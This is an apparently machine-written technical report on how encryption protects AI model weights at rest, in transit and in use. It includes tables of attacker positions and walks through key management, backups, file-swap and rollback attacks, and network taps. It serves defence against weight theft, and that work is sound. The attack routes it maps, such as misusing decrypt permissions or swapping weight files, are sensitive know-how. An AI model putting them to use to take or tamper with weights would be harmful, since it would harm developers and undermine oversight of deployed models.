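# Which attackers encryption of stored and transmitted model weights stops, and which it cannot

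## Where model weights are encrypted and where they are readable

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, over weeks or months of computation. They stay fixed after training, and running the model (inference) consists largely of multiplying inputs by them. On a disk they are ordinary files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI has described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files".

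Encryption converts readable data (plaintext) into data that looks random (ciphertext), and only someone with the right key can convert it back. AI developers encrypt weight files when storing them on disks and sending them over networks, and this protection can be very strong. But a processor needs readable numbers to compute with, so every model in service also exists somewhere as plaintext. Whether encryption stops a thief depends on which copies the thief can reach.

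### Why one copy is enough

The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights as the part of an AI system most worth securing, because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the work of collecting data and improving algorithms. Anyone rebuilding such a model would have to repeat all of this, but a thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

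RAND's prices are two years old and cover models that newer ones have long surpassed, but the imbalance remains. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that a competitor could reuse, adapt or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. The developer cannot monitor the copy or enforce usage restrictions on it, and nobody can recall it. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that weights could be worth billions of dollars commercially and warn that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

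Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. But encryption adds a second target for theft, the data key that encrypts and decrypts a weight file, which is usually only 256 bits (32 bytes) long. An attacker who already has the ciphertext can use a stolen key without making another bulk transfer that someone might notice.

### One weight file from training to inference

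Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on disks, in object stores and in backups. Data in transit is crossing a network or other link, and data in use is in the memory of a machine that is computing with it. A weight file passes through all three states when the model is deployed.

When training ends, the weights are in plaintext in the training cluster's memory. To encrypt them, a program on the cluster requests a data key from the key management system (KMS), the service that holds master keys, controls who may decrypt and logs each request. *Generate data keys*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that the AWS KMS can return the data key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a master key that users cannot download. AWS recommends that the program encrypt the data with the readable key, then erase that key from memory and store the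 encrypted key alongside the encrypted data.

With two layers of keys, the KMS only has to process a 32-byte key, not a terabyte of weights. The developer can also change who may read the weights by changing permissions on the master key, without encrypting the file again. But the encrypted data key is stored with every copy of the file, so anyone who later gains the right to use the master key can open any copy, including one taken off-site a year earlier.

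Some designs divide the file more finely. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a weight-file format that encrypts each tensor (a block of numbers, typically one weight matrix) with its own data key and stores the encrypted keys in the file's header. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this meant 707 tensors and about 178 kilobytes of extra data, which is negligible next to the weights. The header stays readable because loading software needs the tensors' names, shapes and number types to read them. A digital signature protects the header against tampering but does not hide it. Someone with only the encrypted file can therefore still learn a good deal about the model's architecture, which RAND says a thief would also need.

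Next the program uploads the ciphertext and its encrypted data key to the storage service, which replicates them to other regions and a backup archive. The storage service then has no usable key, and the KMS, which holds the master key, has no weights. The training cluster holds the weights in plaintext until someone clears its memory. This assumes client-side encryption, in which the program encrypts the weights before uploading them. Under server-side encryption, the storage service encrypts the weights itself and returns plaintext in response to any request it authorizes.

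A compute host, a server with AI processors, then starts up to serve the model. It downloads the ciphertext, and encryption in transit usually adds another layer with its own temporary keys. The host still cannot read the weights, so it authenticates to the KMS under the account it runs as and submits the encrypted data key. If that account has decrypt permission, the KMS decrypts the data key, logs the request and sends the readable key back.

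CryptoTensors adds more checks to this step. The loading software first verifies the signature on the header, then evaluates a policy embedded in the file, which may require a particular device or an attestation report (signed evidence from hardware about the code it is running). It sends the header and this evidence to a remote key service, which verifies the signature again and applies its own policy before releasing the master key. A compromised host that receives this key could decrypt every data key encrypted under it, possibly including those for other files. In the AWS arrangement, the master key stays inside the KMS, so an attacker on the host has to make a separate, logged request for each encrypted data key.

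Once the host has the data key, it decrypts the weights into its main memory. For a short period, that machine holds the ciphertext, key and plaintext together. Zhu and colleagues' software decrypts each tensor when a program first accesses it, then keeps the plaintext in memory so that later reads skip decryption. In their measurements, loading a tensor of about 300 megabytes took roughly 0.4 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds and copying data between buffers took most of the rest. At that speed, decrypting a terabyte would take about three minutes.

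Last, the host copies the plaintext weights into the memory of its accelerators, the processors (mostly GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. According to Jain and colleagues, in ordinary deployments the weights cross the link between host and accelerator unencrypted when the service starts, and they stay in accelerator memory for as long as it runs. The accelerators never change the weights but read them for every pass through the model. The host can therefore erase the data key and its own copy in main memory after loading, but the accelerators must keep theirs.

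### Why the processor needs plaintext

A model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products. A good cipher leaves no usable relation between a number and its encrypted form, since an attacker could exploit one. Multiplying an input by an encrypted weight therefore gives a meaningless result, so the weights must be decrypted first.

In principle, an accelerator could keep its memory encrypted and decrypt each weight as it enters the chip, but decryption would have to keep up with memory reads. An Nvidia H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, several hundred times the rate at which Zhu and colleagues' software decrypted on a general-purpose processor. Dedicated circuits would narrow that gap considerably, but Jain and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive and give this as the reason accelerator memory holds plaintext. Confidential computing, which Anthropic treats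 as one component of its weight security, restricts who else can read the weights where the arithmetic happens, but the weights are still in readable form there.

Homomorphic encryption is the one real exception. It allows arithmetic on ciphertext, and decrypting the output gives the result of the same arithmetic on plaintext. It is far too slow for frontier models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 94.5 seconds on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight, just to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Such systems also encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server, as *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both state. Encrypting the weights too would require multiplying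 ciphertext by ciphertext throughout, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as especially computationally demanding.

### The test

Encryption stops an attacker who obtains ciphertext but can obtain neither the key, nor an authorized decryption, nor the plaintext.

Encryption protects the weights from an attacker who meets that description about as well as any security measure can. A 256-bit key has roughly 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need on the order of 10<sup>51</sup> years to find the right one. This assumes that the cipher is sound and correctly implemented and that nobody can guess the key, which is a fair assumption when competent people use standard software. An attacker who wants the weights will look for a way around the cipher, and the test lists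 three.

An attacker might find **the key** in a host's memory during loading, in a configuration file or in the KMS itself. The key is useless without the ciphertext, but an attacker can steal the two at different times and in either order. If an old backup leaks, it stays unreadable only as long as its key stays secret.

An attacker who takes over an account with decrypt permission does not need to steal a key. The KMS receives a valid request and processes it. The encryption still works as designed, but access controls have failed to keep the attacker from making the request.

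**The plaintext.** Here the attacker bypasses keys and ciphertext entirely and reads the weights where a machine is using them.

Claims about encrypted weights often cover less than they seem to because of the assumptions behind them. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the entire model file and any tool for analysing it, but no decryption keys. They also assume a trustworthy key service, and they place its protection and the distribution of keys outside the paper's scope. These assumptions are reasonable for evaluating a file format, but a developer deciding how safe its weights are will find most of the hard questions in how the key service is protected and how keys are distributed.

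### An example deployment

In this hypothetical deployment, a developer stores a model's one trillion parameters at one byte each, so the weights occupy one terabyte (1 TB). The storage service keeps an encrypted copy in each of three regions, and a backup archive holds a fourth. To serve customers, the developer runs 100 replicas, each a complete copy of the model spread over a group of accelerators. Each replica loads the weights once and runs for months.

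Counting one encrypted stored copy per region, there are 104 complete copies of the weights. Four are in storage, and the other 100 are plaintext in running replicas. On accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as the H100, each replica needs at least thirteen devices for the weights alone, so at least 1,300 devices hold readable weights. A replica's hosts need the data key for only a few minutes at start-up, but the plaintext stays in memory until the replica shuts down. A developer could truthfully report that it encrypts every stored copy of this model, but that report would cover only the four copies in storage.

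Some plaintext copies of the weights are easier to reach than others. The obvious way to reach them is to take over the host. Jain and colleagues describe three other positions for an attacker, all outside the software that serves the model: another machine on the same infrastructure, another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed fabric, and physical access to the hardware. An attacker in any of these positions gets raw bytes without the records that show where each tensor is stored. Jain and colleagues argue that the missing records hardly matter in an unprotected deployment, because serving software places weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which lets an attacker work out the structure.

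The table applies the test to each attacker position. It assumes client-side encryption unless it says otherwise, and no confidential computing.

| Attacker position | What the attacker sees | Key or decryption within reach | Extent in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen storage drive | Ciphertext, often only fragments of a file | None | Part of one regional copy |
| Leaked backup | Ciphertext with its encrypted data key | None, unless the key leaks separately | One complete copy |
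| Intruder in the storage service | Ciphertext; possibly plaintext under server-side encryption | None; under server-side encryption, perhaps an authorized request | All three regional copies, and the archive if the same service holds it |
| Tap on the network between storage and host | Ciphertext inside a further layer of link encryption | None | One copy for each replica that loads |
| Tap on the link between host and accelerator | Plaintext during loading | Not needed | The part of a replica that crosses that link |
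| Control of a compute host | Plaintext for months; ciphertext and data key during loading | Data key, and often the host's own decrypt permission | One replica, or that host's part of it |
| Outside access to accelerator memory | Plaintext as raw bytes, without a record of the layout | Not needed | The devices within reach, out of at least 1,300 |
| Insider's account with decrypt permission | Plaintext of any file the account can also download | Authorized decryption | The complete model, from any stored copy |
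| Intruder in the KMS | Keys, but no weights | All keys under the master keys within reach | Nothing until the attacker also obtains one of the four ciphertext copies |

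## Stolen drives, leaked backups and intruders in the storage service

A developer that says it encrypts its weights at rest could be doing so at any of four layers of the storage system. All four can use the same cipher and key length, but they differ in which component holds the key. Anyone who controls that component, or can get it to serve a request, can read the weights in plaintext.

### Four layers of storage encryption

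A self-encrypting drive contains a circuit that encrypts all data on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, with a key that is supposed to stay in the drive. Volume encryption, such as BitLocker on Windows or dm-crypt on Linux, does the same in software on the machine the drive is attached to. In both cases, a password or a security chip unlocks the storage once, usually when the machine starts, and from then on every program on the machine can read files as though they were not encrypted.

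The other two layers are server-side and client-side encryption. With server-side encryption, the storage service may manage the keys itself, or a KMS may hold the master key, with a separate list of who can use that key. With client-side encryption, the storage service handles only ciphertext.

Server-side encryption is popular because people can use it without noticing it. Pettitt (2017), in *Encryption at rest*, a white paper for the security firm NCC Group, quotes Amazon's documentation for its S3 storage service, according to which "there is no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects" for anyone with access permissions. Pettitt concludes that anyone who reaches the data through the customer's own application can read it too.

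Specialists disagree about what "at rest" means. Some count only data on a device that is switched off, and by that definition encrypting a server that runs all year is pointless. Others count anything on a disk. The stricter definition is closer to the protection that drive and volume encryption provides. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by the security engineer Scott Arciszewski in *Encryption At Rest*, writes that encrypting a hard drive helps against someone who gets hold of the disk while it is switched off, and against hardly anyone else.

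A developer can combine the layers by keeping a client-side encrypted file in a server-side encrypted store on self-encrypting drives. Each layer protects the file only from attackers who cannot use that layer's key.

### A drive that leaves the building

In 2003 two men who claimed to work for a maintenance contractor walked into a server room of the Australian customs service at Sydney Airport. Pettitt recounts that staff left them alone there for several hours, and that they carried two servers out past the security desk. Drives can also expose data through careless disposal. An NHS trust in Britain was fined £200,000 in 2013 after hard drives from its PCs turned up for sale on eBay, one of them with recoverable records of 2,000 children and 900 adults. The trust had hired a data-destruction company and held its certificates of destruction.

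A storage service normally spreads a one-terabyte file over many drives, so someone who steals a single drive from a data centre probably gets only fragments, but a portable disk or a researcher's workstation may hold the whole model. If the drive is switched off, any of the four layers protects the data on it, provided the thief does not also get the key.

Keeping the key from a thief is harder with a server than with a laptop. A laptop's owner types a password, but a server may have to restart at night with nobody present, so it takes its volume key from a security chip on its own board or fetches it over the network. If the key comes from the chip, a thief who takes only the drive gets ciphertext, but one who takes the whole machine can switch it on and the machine will unlock the drive. He still has to get past the login, which is access control rather than encryption. If the server fetches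 its key over the network, a thief who steals the server doesn't get the key, as long as the key service refuses requests from outside.

Self-encrypting drives can break the same proviso without the owner being able to tell. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of solid-state drives produced between 2014 and 2018 by three manufacturers, which together made roughly 60 per cent of the solid-state drives sold in that period. The researchers assumed the situation that suits disk encryption best, in which the machine is off, the attacker has the drive, and the owner knows this and will not type the password again. On many models the attacker could still recover all the data without any password or key.

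The fault was mostly in how the drives handled passwords. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything, even if the owner never sets a password, so protecting the data depends on protecting one short key. In a sound design, the password is needed to decrypt that key, and the drive cannot read its contents without it. In a flawed design, the firmware only checks the password, then uses a key it could have used without it. A thief who bypasses that check can read the data, because everything needed to decrypt it is on the drive.

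Meijer and van Gastel also describe subtler flaws. Flash memory wears out, so drives write new data to fresh cells and leave the old version in place for a while. If a drive first stores its key unprotected and encrypts it only when the owner sets a password, the unprotected version may survive in an old cell. Some drives let the owner divide the disk into ranges with separate passwords, but a naive design uses one key for all of them. BitLocker leaves part of the disk unlocked so the computer can read the partition table, and on a drive with a single key this exposes the key to the rest.

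They put much of the blame on the standards. The older standard, ATA, defines passwords for access control but does not require encryption. The newer one, Opal, requires a strong cipher. It also requires support for many passwords that each unlock many ranges of the drive, but it gives no guidance on deriving the keys and has no reference implementation. Compliance tests check only whether a drive responds correctly to a sequence of commands, so a drive with a worthless key scheme can pass.

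Many owners did not know that they depended on the drive's own encryption, because BitLocker by default switched off its software encryption when a drive advertised its own. Microsoft reversed that default in a preview version of Windows 10 after the researchers disclosed the flaws publicly in November 2018. The vulnerability record kept by CERT/CC, a coordination centre for security flaws, lists Western Digital as affected and includes a recommendation to update the firmware of Samsung's portable drives. Seagate told the centre that its drives had certified mitigations.

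The study covered older PC drives, such as the Samsung 840 EVO and the Crucial MX100, so it doesn't show that drives in a 2026 data centre have the same flaws. But buyers of new drives still rely on a key scheme they probably cannot inspect. Meijer and van Gastel recommend adding software encryption whose workings outsiders can check. They note that encrypting in the drive is no longer faster, because processors now have built-in encryption instructions. If weights are encrypted client-side, the quality of the drive's own encryption hardly matters.

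Running machines are more exposed, because software encryption normally keeps its key in main memory. Memory chips hold their contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer if they are cold. In a cold-boot attack, which RAND lists among the methods of well-equipped attackers, someone chills the chips, restarts the computer with special software and recovers the remaining contents, including encryption keys. Meijer and van Gastel reject the argument, often made by vendors, that self-encrypting drives avoid the problem because the key never enters main memory. The operating system usually keeps a secret that unlocks the drive, so that the machine can wake from sleep without asking for a password. The drive holds its key in its own controller's memory, and many drives have an exposed debugging port. An attacker at a running machine can also take over a drive that is already unlocked.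 Some software keeps keys in processor registers instead of memory, which helps, but common products do not work this way.

A cold-boot attack on a storage server that holds client-side encrypted weights gains nothing, because the server has neither the key nor the plaintext in its memory. The attack could recover both from an engineer's workstation that has just decrypted a checkpoint.

An attacker who can reach a machine twice may not need to break the encryption. RAND warns that physical access usually turns into access to data even when the data is encrypted, because the intruder can leave a device or program behind and wait for a legitimate user to log in. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keyloggers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs about $180. A security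 chip can refuse to release the key if someone has altered the start-up software, but Meijer and van Gastel know of no meaningful countermeasure to a hardware keylogger. So a workstation that disappears for an afternoon and comes back can be more dangerous than one that a thief keeps, because a legitimate user may type a password into it after it returns.

### Backups and forgotten checkpoints

An attacker may find a copy of the weights that the security team doesn't know about. RAND mentions backups, local copies made by research teams, copies that a researcher meant to delete, and checkpoints left over from training. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights saved during training so that the run can resume after a crash. If the developer in the example saved one every day for 90 days, it would have 90 more terabytes of weights, and the checkpoints from the last few weeks would probably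 be nearly as good as the finished model. If the developer encrypted only the final file, it could truthfully say that all four stored copies of the released model are encrypted, even though the checkpoints are not.

RAND's examples of stray copies come from outside AI, but model weights can be exposed in the same ways. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied the records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel (RAND's figure) onto a laptop, which a thief then stole. Attackers found backups of Uber databases containing user data in a non-production environment with weaker security. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with details of security patrols and camera locations on it. Volume encryption would have protected the data on the laptop or the stick if the device was off or locked and the password was not with it. It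 probably would not have protected Uber's backups, because attackers who get into a running environment read files through a system that has already unlocked its disks.

Whether a backup is encrypted depends on where the backup program reads the data. The program normally runs above the drive and volume layers, so it receives plaintext when it reads a file through the operating system. Unless it does its own encryption, it writes plaintext to the tape or archive, even if every disk in the building is encrypted. An export from a server-side encrypted store has the same weakness. In a forum discussion of Arciszewski's essay, *Encryption at rest*, a database administrator complains that some backup products require unencrypted backups so that they can compress and encrypt them themselves, which he calls a data breach waiting to happen. His team encrypts each backup before sending it to several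 places, and doesn't trust any of them to encrypt it properly. Client-side encryption of weights also happens before upload, so the file stays ciphertext wherever anyone copies it.

The key must also stay out of the backup. When attackers published the data of the dating site Ashley Madison in 2015, some of it was strongly encrypted, but Pettitt reports that the company had left the keys in easily accessible places on its network and that the attackers could use them. In 2017, an intruder with the cloud access keys of OneLogin, a company that manages log-ins for other businesses, spent about seven hours in its systems before staff noticed. OneLogin's software had to decrypt customers' stored credentials without a human present, so the keys and the data were both inside the environment the intruder had entered. The company therefore could not rule out that the intruder had decrypted the credentials.

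A model-serving system also has to decrypt without a human present. If the master key is kept in a key-management service (KMS), an old backup that includes its encrypted data key can be read only after the KMS decrypts that key. *Protect data at rest*, documentation from HashiCorp, which sells key-management software, gives the general rule that keys should be stored separately from the data they protect. An archive containing both the weights and a restorable copy of the KMS would break that rule.

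### Open stores, administrators and read access

An attacker doesn't need to steal a drive if a misconfigured storage service lets anyone read the data. In June 2017, a database of 198 million American voters, compiled for the Republican Party, was found on an Amazon S3 account that anyone could read. Pettitt thinks it reasonable to assume that Amazon had encrypted the data on the underlying drives and decrypted it for every visitor. He infers this from how S3 works, and it fits the rest of his account. If he is right, the encryption worked correctly but did not stop anyone from reading the data.

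Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of data in 2023. According to RAND, the cause was an access token for its Azure cloud that gave permission to read far more than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Ordinary server-side encryption could not have protected the files, because the storage service decrypts them for anyone with a valid token. Such a leak can also expose other data later, since someone who already has an encrypted weight file from elsewhere could search the backups for its key.

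According to RAND, Capital One's 2019 breach began with a misconfigured firewall and exposed the bank account information of 80,000 customers. Whether encryption could have limited a breach like this depends on whose permissions the intruder acquires. If he reaches the storage service as one of the company's own servers, server-side encryption doesn't stop him, because the service decrypts files for him as it would for that server. A key management service with separate permissions stops him only if the server can read the files but isn't allowed to use their key, and servers that work with the files normally have both permissions.

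Separate key permissions help when someone opens a store to the public by mistake. An anonymous visitor may then have permission to read the file but not to use the master key, so the request fails. "Server-side encryption" on a security questionnaire is therefore too vague to earn a fixed amount of credit. If the service uses keys automatically for every permitted reader, the encryption protects against theft of the service's disks. If the customer controls the master key, the encryption can also protect against some configuration errors.

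Storage administrators can bypass ordinary file permissions. Pettitt explains that an operating system enforces permissions by checking a label attached to the file, which the root user on a Linux machine can ignore. Encryption changes the file's contents, so an administrator without the key gets only ciphertext, provided the file was encrypted before it reached the administrator's machine. Drive and volume encryption on that machine don't stop the administrator because they are already unlocked. The operating system decrypts for every process, including the attacker's, as Copes writes in *Threat-model encrypted data*.

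Whether server-side encryption stops a malicious administrator depends on that administrator's job. One who replaces failed disks sees only ciphertext, but one who can change the encryption software can capture files or keys as requests pass through. The customer has to take the provider's word for how well it separates those jobs and secures the service. RAND cites ChaosDB, an attack on Azure that allowed the remote takeover of customers' accounts. Client-side encryption removes most of this dependence on the provider. An intruder in the storage service cannot read the files, but can still see their sizes and when they changed, and can delete or replace them.

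The table sets the positions against the layers. It takes each layer on its own.

| Attacker position | Drive encryption | Volume encryption | Server-side encryption | Client-side encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive stolen or discarded while off | Stops the attacker if the firmware is sound and the drive locked | Stops the attacker if the key is not on the drive | Stops the attacker | Stops the attacker |
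| Whole storage server stolen | Fails if the server unlocks itself | Fails if the server unlocks itself | Stops the attacker if the keys are elsewhere | Stops the attacker |
| Physical access to a running storage server | Fails | Fails | Keys and plaintext of current requests may be in memory | Stops the attacker |
| Backup or export made by ordinary reading | Fails | Fails | Fails | Stops the attacker if the key is not in the backup |
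| Checkpoint saved outside the main store | Depends on the other device | Depends on the other device | No cover | Stops the attacker only if the program encrypted the checkpoint too |
| Store open to the public | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless readers need separate permission to use the key | Stops the attacker |
| Storage administrator | Fails | Fails | Stops one who handles only disks | Stops reading, but not deletion or replacement |
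| Account with read access only | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless readers need separate permission to use the key | Stops the attacker |

An account that can both read the file and decrypt it gets through every column, and the defences against it lie outside storage.

### Erasing weights by destroying the key

Encryption also solves the problem of making weights unrecoverable when a developer retires a drive or a whole model. Overwriting them is less reliable than it used to be, as the US standards institute NIST explained in a July 2025 draft of its guidelines on wiping storage media. A drive might have 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity but offer the user only 900, keeping the rest as spare cells. User data can end up anywhere in the 1,024, and ordinary write commands may not reach all of it.

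The draft distinguishes three methods: clearing, purging and destroying the medium. Clearing protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques and may leave the drive reusable. Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging in which the owner destroys the key and leaves the ciphertext in place. It may be the only viable option for cloud storage, according to the draft, because customers have no access to the physical drives that hold their data.

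The final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It keeps and expands its own guidance on cryptographic erasure, but now refers readers to outside standards such as IEEE 2883 for every other technique. According to NIST (2025), the new edition widens the range of keys that an owner may destroy to erase data, adopts an international standard for wiping keys, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are potentially acceptable. The last change applies to weights in a cloud store with a master key in a KMS.

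Suppose the three regional copies and the archive in the example deployment all depend on one master key. Destroying that key, along with any loose copies of the data key, makes all four unreadable at once, without anyone having to retrieve the archive. It also makes a copy that a thief took last year unreadable, if the thief has not yet decrypted it. No other measure can do this to a stolen file. The 100 running replicas hold plaintext and keep running, so the developer has to shut them down separately.

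Cryptographic erasure can fail if the medium ever held plaintext. A drive that stored weights for a month before someone turned on volume encryption may still have some of them in its spare cells. Erasure also fails if any copy of the key survives, but keeping only one copy risks losing the data. Pettitt warns of the "bus factor", the number of people whose sudden absence would leave an organisation without its keys and therefore without its data. A developer that has spent a hundred million dollars on a training run will want backup copies of the key, and will have to destroy all of them to erase the weights.

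Routine key rotation does not make a leaked backup unreadable. In the usual procedure, as HashiCorp describes it, the owner creates a new master key and encrypts the existing data key again under it. The weight file and the data key that decrypts it stay the same. A leaked backup still contains the data key encrypted under the old master key, so anyone who can use the old master key can read the backup. Rotating the master key also gives no protection if the data key itself has leaked.

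### Swapped files and old versions

An intruder in the storage service can usually write data as well as read it, so he can alter or move ciphertext even if he cannot decrypt it. BitLocker and similar products encrypt disks in a mode called XTS, which turns each block into ciphertext of the same length. This leaves no room for a check value, so an altered block decrypts to garbage without any error. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag computed with the key, and decryption fails if anyone has changed even one bit.

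The tag proves that the ciphertext is intact, but not that it belongs where it is stored. In an example from Arciszewski's essay, quoted by Willison, Bob has access to an insurance provider's database but not to its keys. He copies Alice's encrypted records over his own and logs in to the provider's web application as himself. The application retrieves the records stored under Bob's account, decrypts them correctly and shows him Alice's data. Bob can read it without breaking the cipher or stealing a key because he can write to the database and the application decrypts for him.

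The remedy is to bind each ciphertext to its context. Authenticated encryption accepts "associated data", which stays readable but is used to calculate the tag. Google's documentation for its cryptography library Tink gives the example of a database cell. If the associated data contains the row and column, the ciphertext decrypts only in that cell. If the insurer had bound each record to its customer's account, decrypting Alice's data in Bob's row would have produced an error.

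The same trick works on weight files if a developer shares keys too widely. Suppose one master key covers both a frontier model and the small models that researchers load on loosely guarded machines. An intruder who can write to the store replaces a small model's file with the frontier file and its encrypted data key. The research machine has permission to use the master key, so it has the KMS decrypt the data key and then loads the frontier weights, which the intruder can reach more easily there. An article from the RSA Conference describes this kind of failure in cloud systems generally, where a shared service permitted to decrypt for several applications handles one application's data in another's workflow. Binding the file to the model's name and permitted environment prevents the swap, as long as the KMS or the loading software gets the expected values from somewhere other than the file.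 Using separate master keys for the two environments also prevents it and is easier to check.

An intruder who replaces the current weights with an old version is harder to stop. Last year's weights are a genuine file, and their tag is valid for the name and version they carry. The digital signature that CryptoTensors puts on a file's header doesn't prevent the swap either, since the developer signed the old file too. The intruder learns nothing about the weights, but he can get the developer to serve a model that lacks a year of safety fixes. To detect this, the host must check the file's version against a record that someone who controls the storage service cannot change.

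## Interception on network links and in physical transfer

Every deployment sends the stored weights across at least one network to the machine that runs them. If the developer encrypted the file client-side, an eavesdropper cannot read the weights even if the link's own encryption fails. But link encryption is the only protection for the plaintext data key that the KMS returns to the host. Under server-side encryption, it is also the only protection for the weights in transit.

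Once several accelerators have loaded a model to serve it together, each usually keeps its own slice of the weights and sends the others intermediate results, so a tap on the links between them yields mostly those results. Training exposes the weights more, because many training systems spread them over the accelerators to save memory, and at every step each accelerator receives the parts it lacks from the others. A listener could therefore collect the whole model. Gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, cross the same links. In principle, someone with an early checkpoint, every later gradient and the exact training settings could compute the final weights.

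### A TLS session, step by step

Storage services and key management systems normally communicate over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects web browsing. In the example deployment, a host might use TLS 1.3 to download the one-terabyte file.

The host sends a greeting with the ciphers it supports and a fresh public value for key agreement. In the classic Diffie–Hellman method, the host picks a secret number *a* and sends *g<sup>a</sup>* modulo a large prime, where *g* and the prime are public. The service picks its own secret *b* and replies with *g<sup>b</sup>*. Each side raises the value it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at *g<sup>ab</sup>*. A listener sees *g<sup>a</sup>* and *g<sup>b</sup>*, but no ordinary computer can recover the shared number from them in a useful time. Most connections now use the same construction on an elliptic curve,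 which allows shorter values. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared number and a hash of the messages so far, and encrypt everything after the service's first reply.

At this point the host shares a secret with another party, which may be an attacker in the middle running a separate key agreement with each side. The service therefore sends a certificate, in which an authority the host trusts vouches for the service's public key. The service also signs a hash of the conversation with the matching private key. If an attacker forwarded this signature, the host would reject it, because the two conversations contain different public values and so have different hashes. The host proves its own identity with a certificate or, as is more common with cloud storage, by signing its requests with its account credentials.

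TLS then sends the file in records of at most 16,384 bytes. Each record has an authentication tag, and its encryption depends on a count of records that both sides keep, so decryption fails if anyone alters, repeats or reorders one. A terabyte takes about 61 million records. For AES-GCM, a very common authenticated cipher, the TLS specification advises changing keys after about 24 million full-size records. A single connection following this advice would change keys twice, though in practice software splits such a download over many connections.

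### Where TLS, IPsec and MACsec end

TLS encrypts traffic between two programs. IPsec works a level lower, on internet packets, and runs between two machines or between two gateways at the edges of different sites. With gateways, packets travel unencrypted between each machine and its gateway unless the programs also use TLS. MACsec works lower still, on Ethernet frames, and covers a single cable between neighbouring devices. Every switch on the route decrypts each frame and encrypts it again for the next cable, so an intruder in a switch can read traffic that MACsec hides from someone tapping the cables.

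The three can run on top of each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that AI networks need more than one of them, partly because IPsec protects traffic between endpoints without distinguishing which job it belongs to.

A TLS session can also end earlier than the user expects. Large services often put a proxy or load balancer in front of their servers to decrypt incoming traffic and pass it on. If the proxy opens a new TLS session to the server behind it, both links carry ciphertext, but the proxy still handles plaintext. If it doesn't, anyone who intercepts traffic on the internal network can read it. Client-side encryption protects the weight file in both cases.

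Cloud providers add their own encryption underneath, with its own end points. AWS (2025) says that it encrypts all traffic between its data centres before the traffic leaves its secure facilities, and that its modern servers encrypt traffic to each other in hardware. According to its documentation, only some types of AWS instance (a rented virtual server) do this automatically. In *Scope of encryption when running ECS on Nitro instances*, a thread on AWS's community forum, a customer found that traffic passing through a load balancer was not covered either. AWS extended the hardware encryption to load balancers in November 2025.

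Such gaps are easy to miss, because an unencrypted connection works just as well. *Data in transit encryption on Amazon FSx for NetApp ONTAP*, a guide to one of Amazon's file-storage services, warns of "silent cleartext vulnerabilities" in file-sharing protocols that have no encryption of their own. The hardware encryption can cover them, but only if the client is a compatible server. AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit* describes network logs that customers can use to find such cases. The logs label each flow as unencrypted, encrypted by the hardware or encrypted by the application. AWS partly infers the last label, giving it to flows to certain services on port 443, the usual port for TLS. A stricter setting prevents customers from creating resources that cannot encrypt traffic, unless they make an exception.

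### The taps on Google's private links

In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, based on documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from the private fibre links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Users' connections to Google were encrypted at the time, but a hand-drawn sketch in the documents showed that they ended at a Google server, where a note said encryption was "added and removed here". Beyond that server, data moved between data centres in plaintext, over links that Google had treated as part of its own premises.

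Google had begun encrypting these links before the story appeared and had sped up the work that summer, after Snowden's earlier disclosures. In March 2014 it announced that it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres. Large clouds now normally encrypt traffic between data centres, as AWS's description of its own network suggests. A developer that leases fibre between its own sites still has to arrange encryption itself, and the 2013 taps are a good reason not to assume that a private line is protected.

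### Links inside the cluster

Accelerators in one server usually exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between its GPUs, and reach the server's main processor over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Between servers, AI clusters rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), as *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes. RDMA lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. A compatible card transfers the data straight into accelerator memory. RDMA runs over InfiniBand, a specialised network, or over Ethernet, in a version called RoCE.

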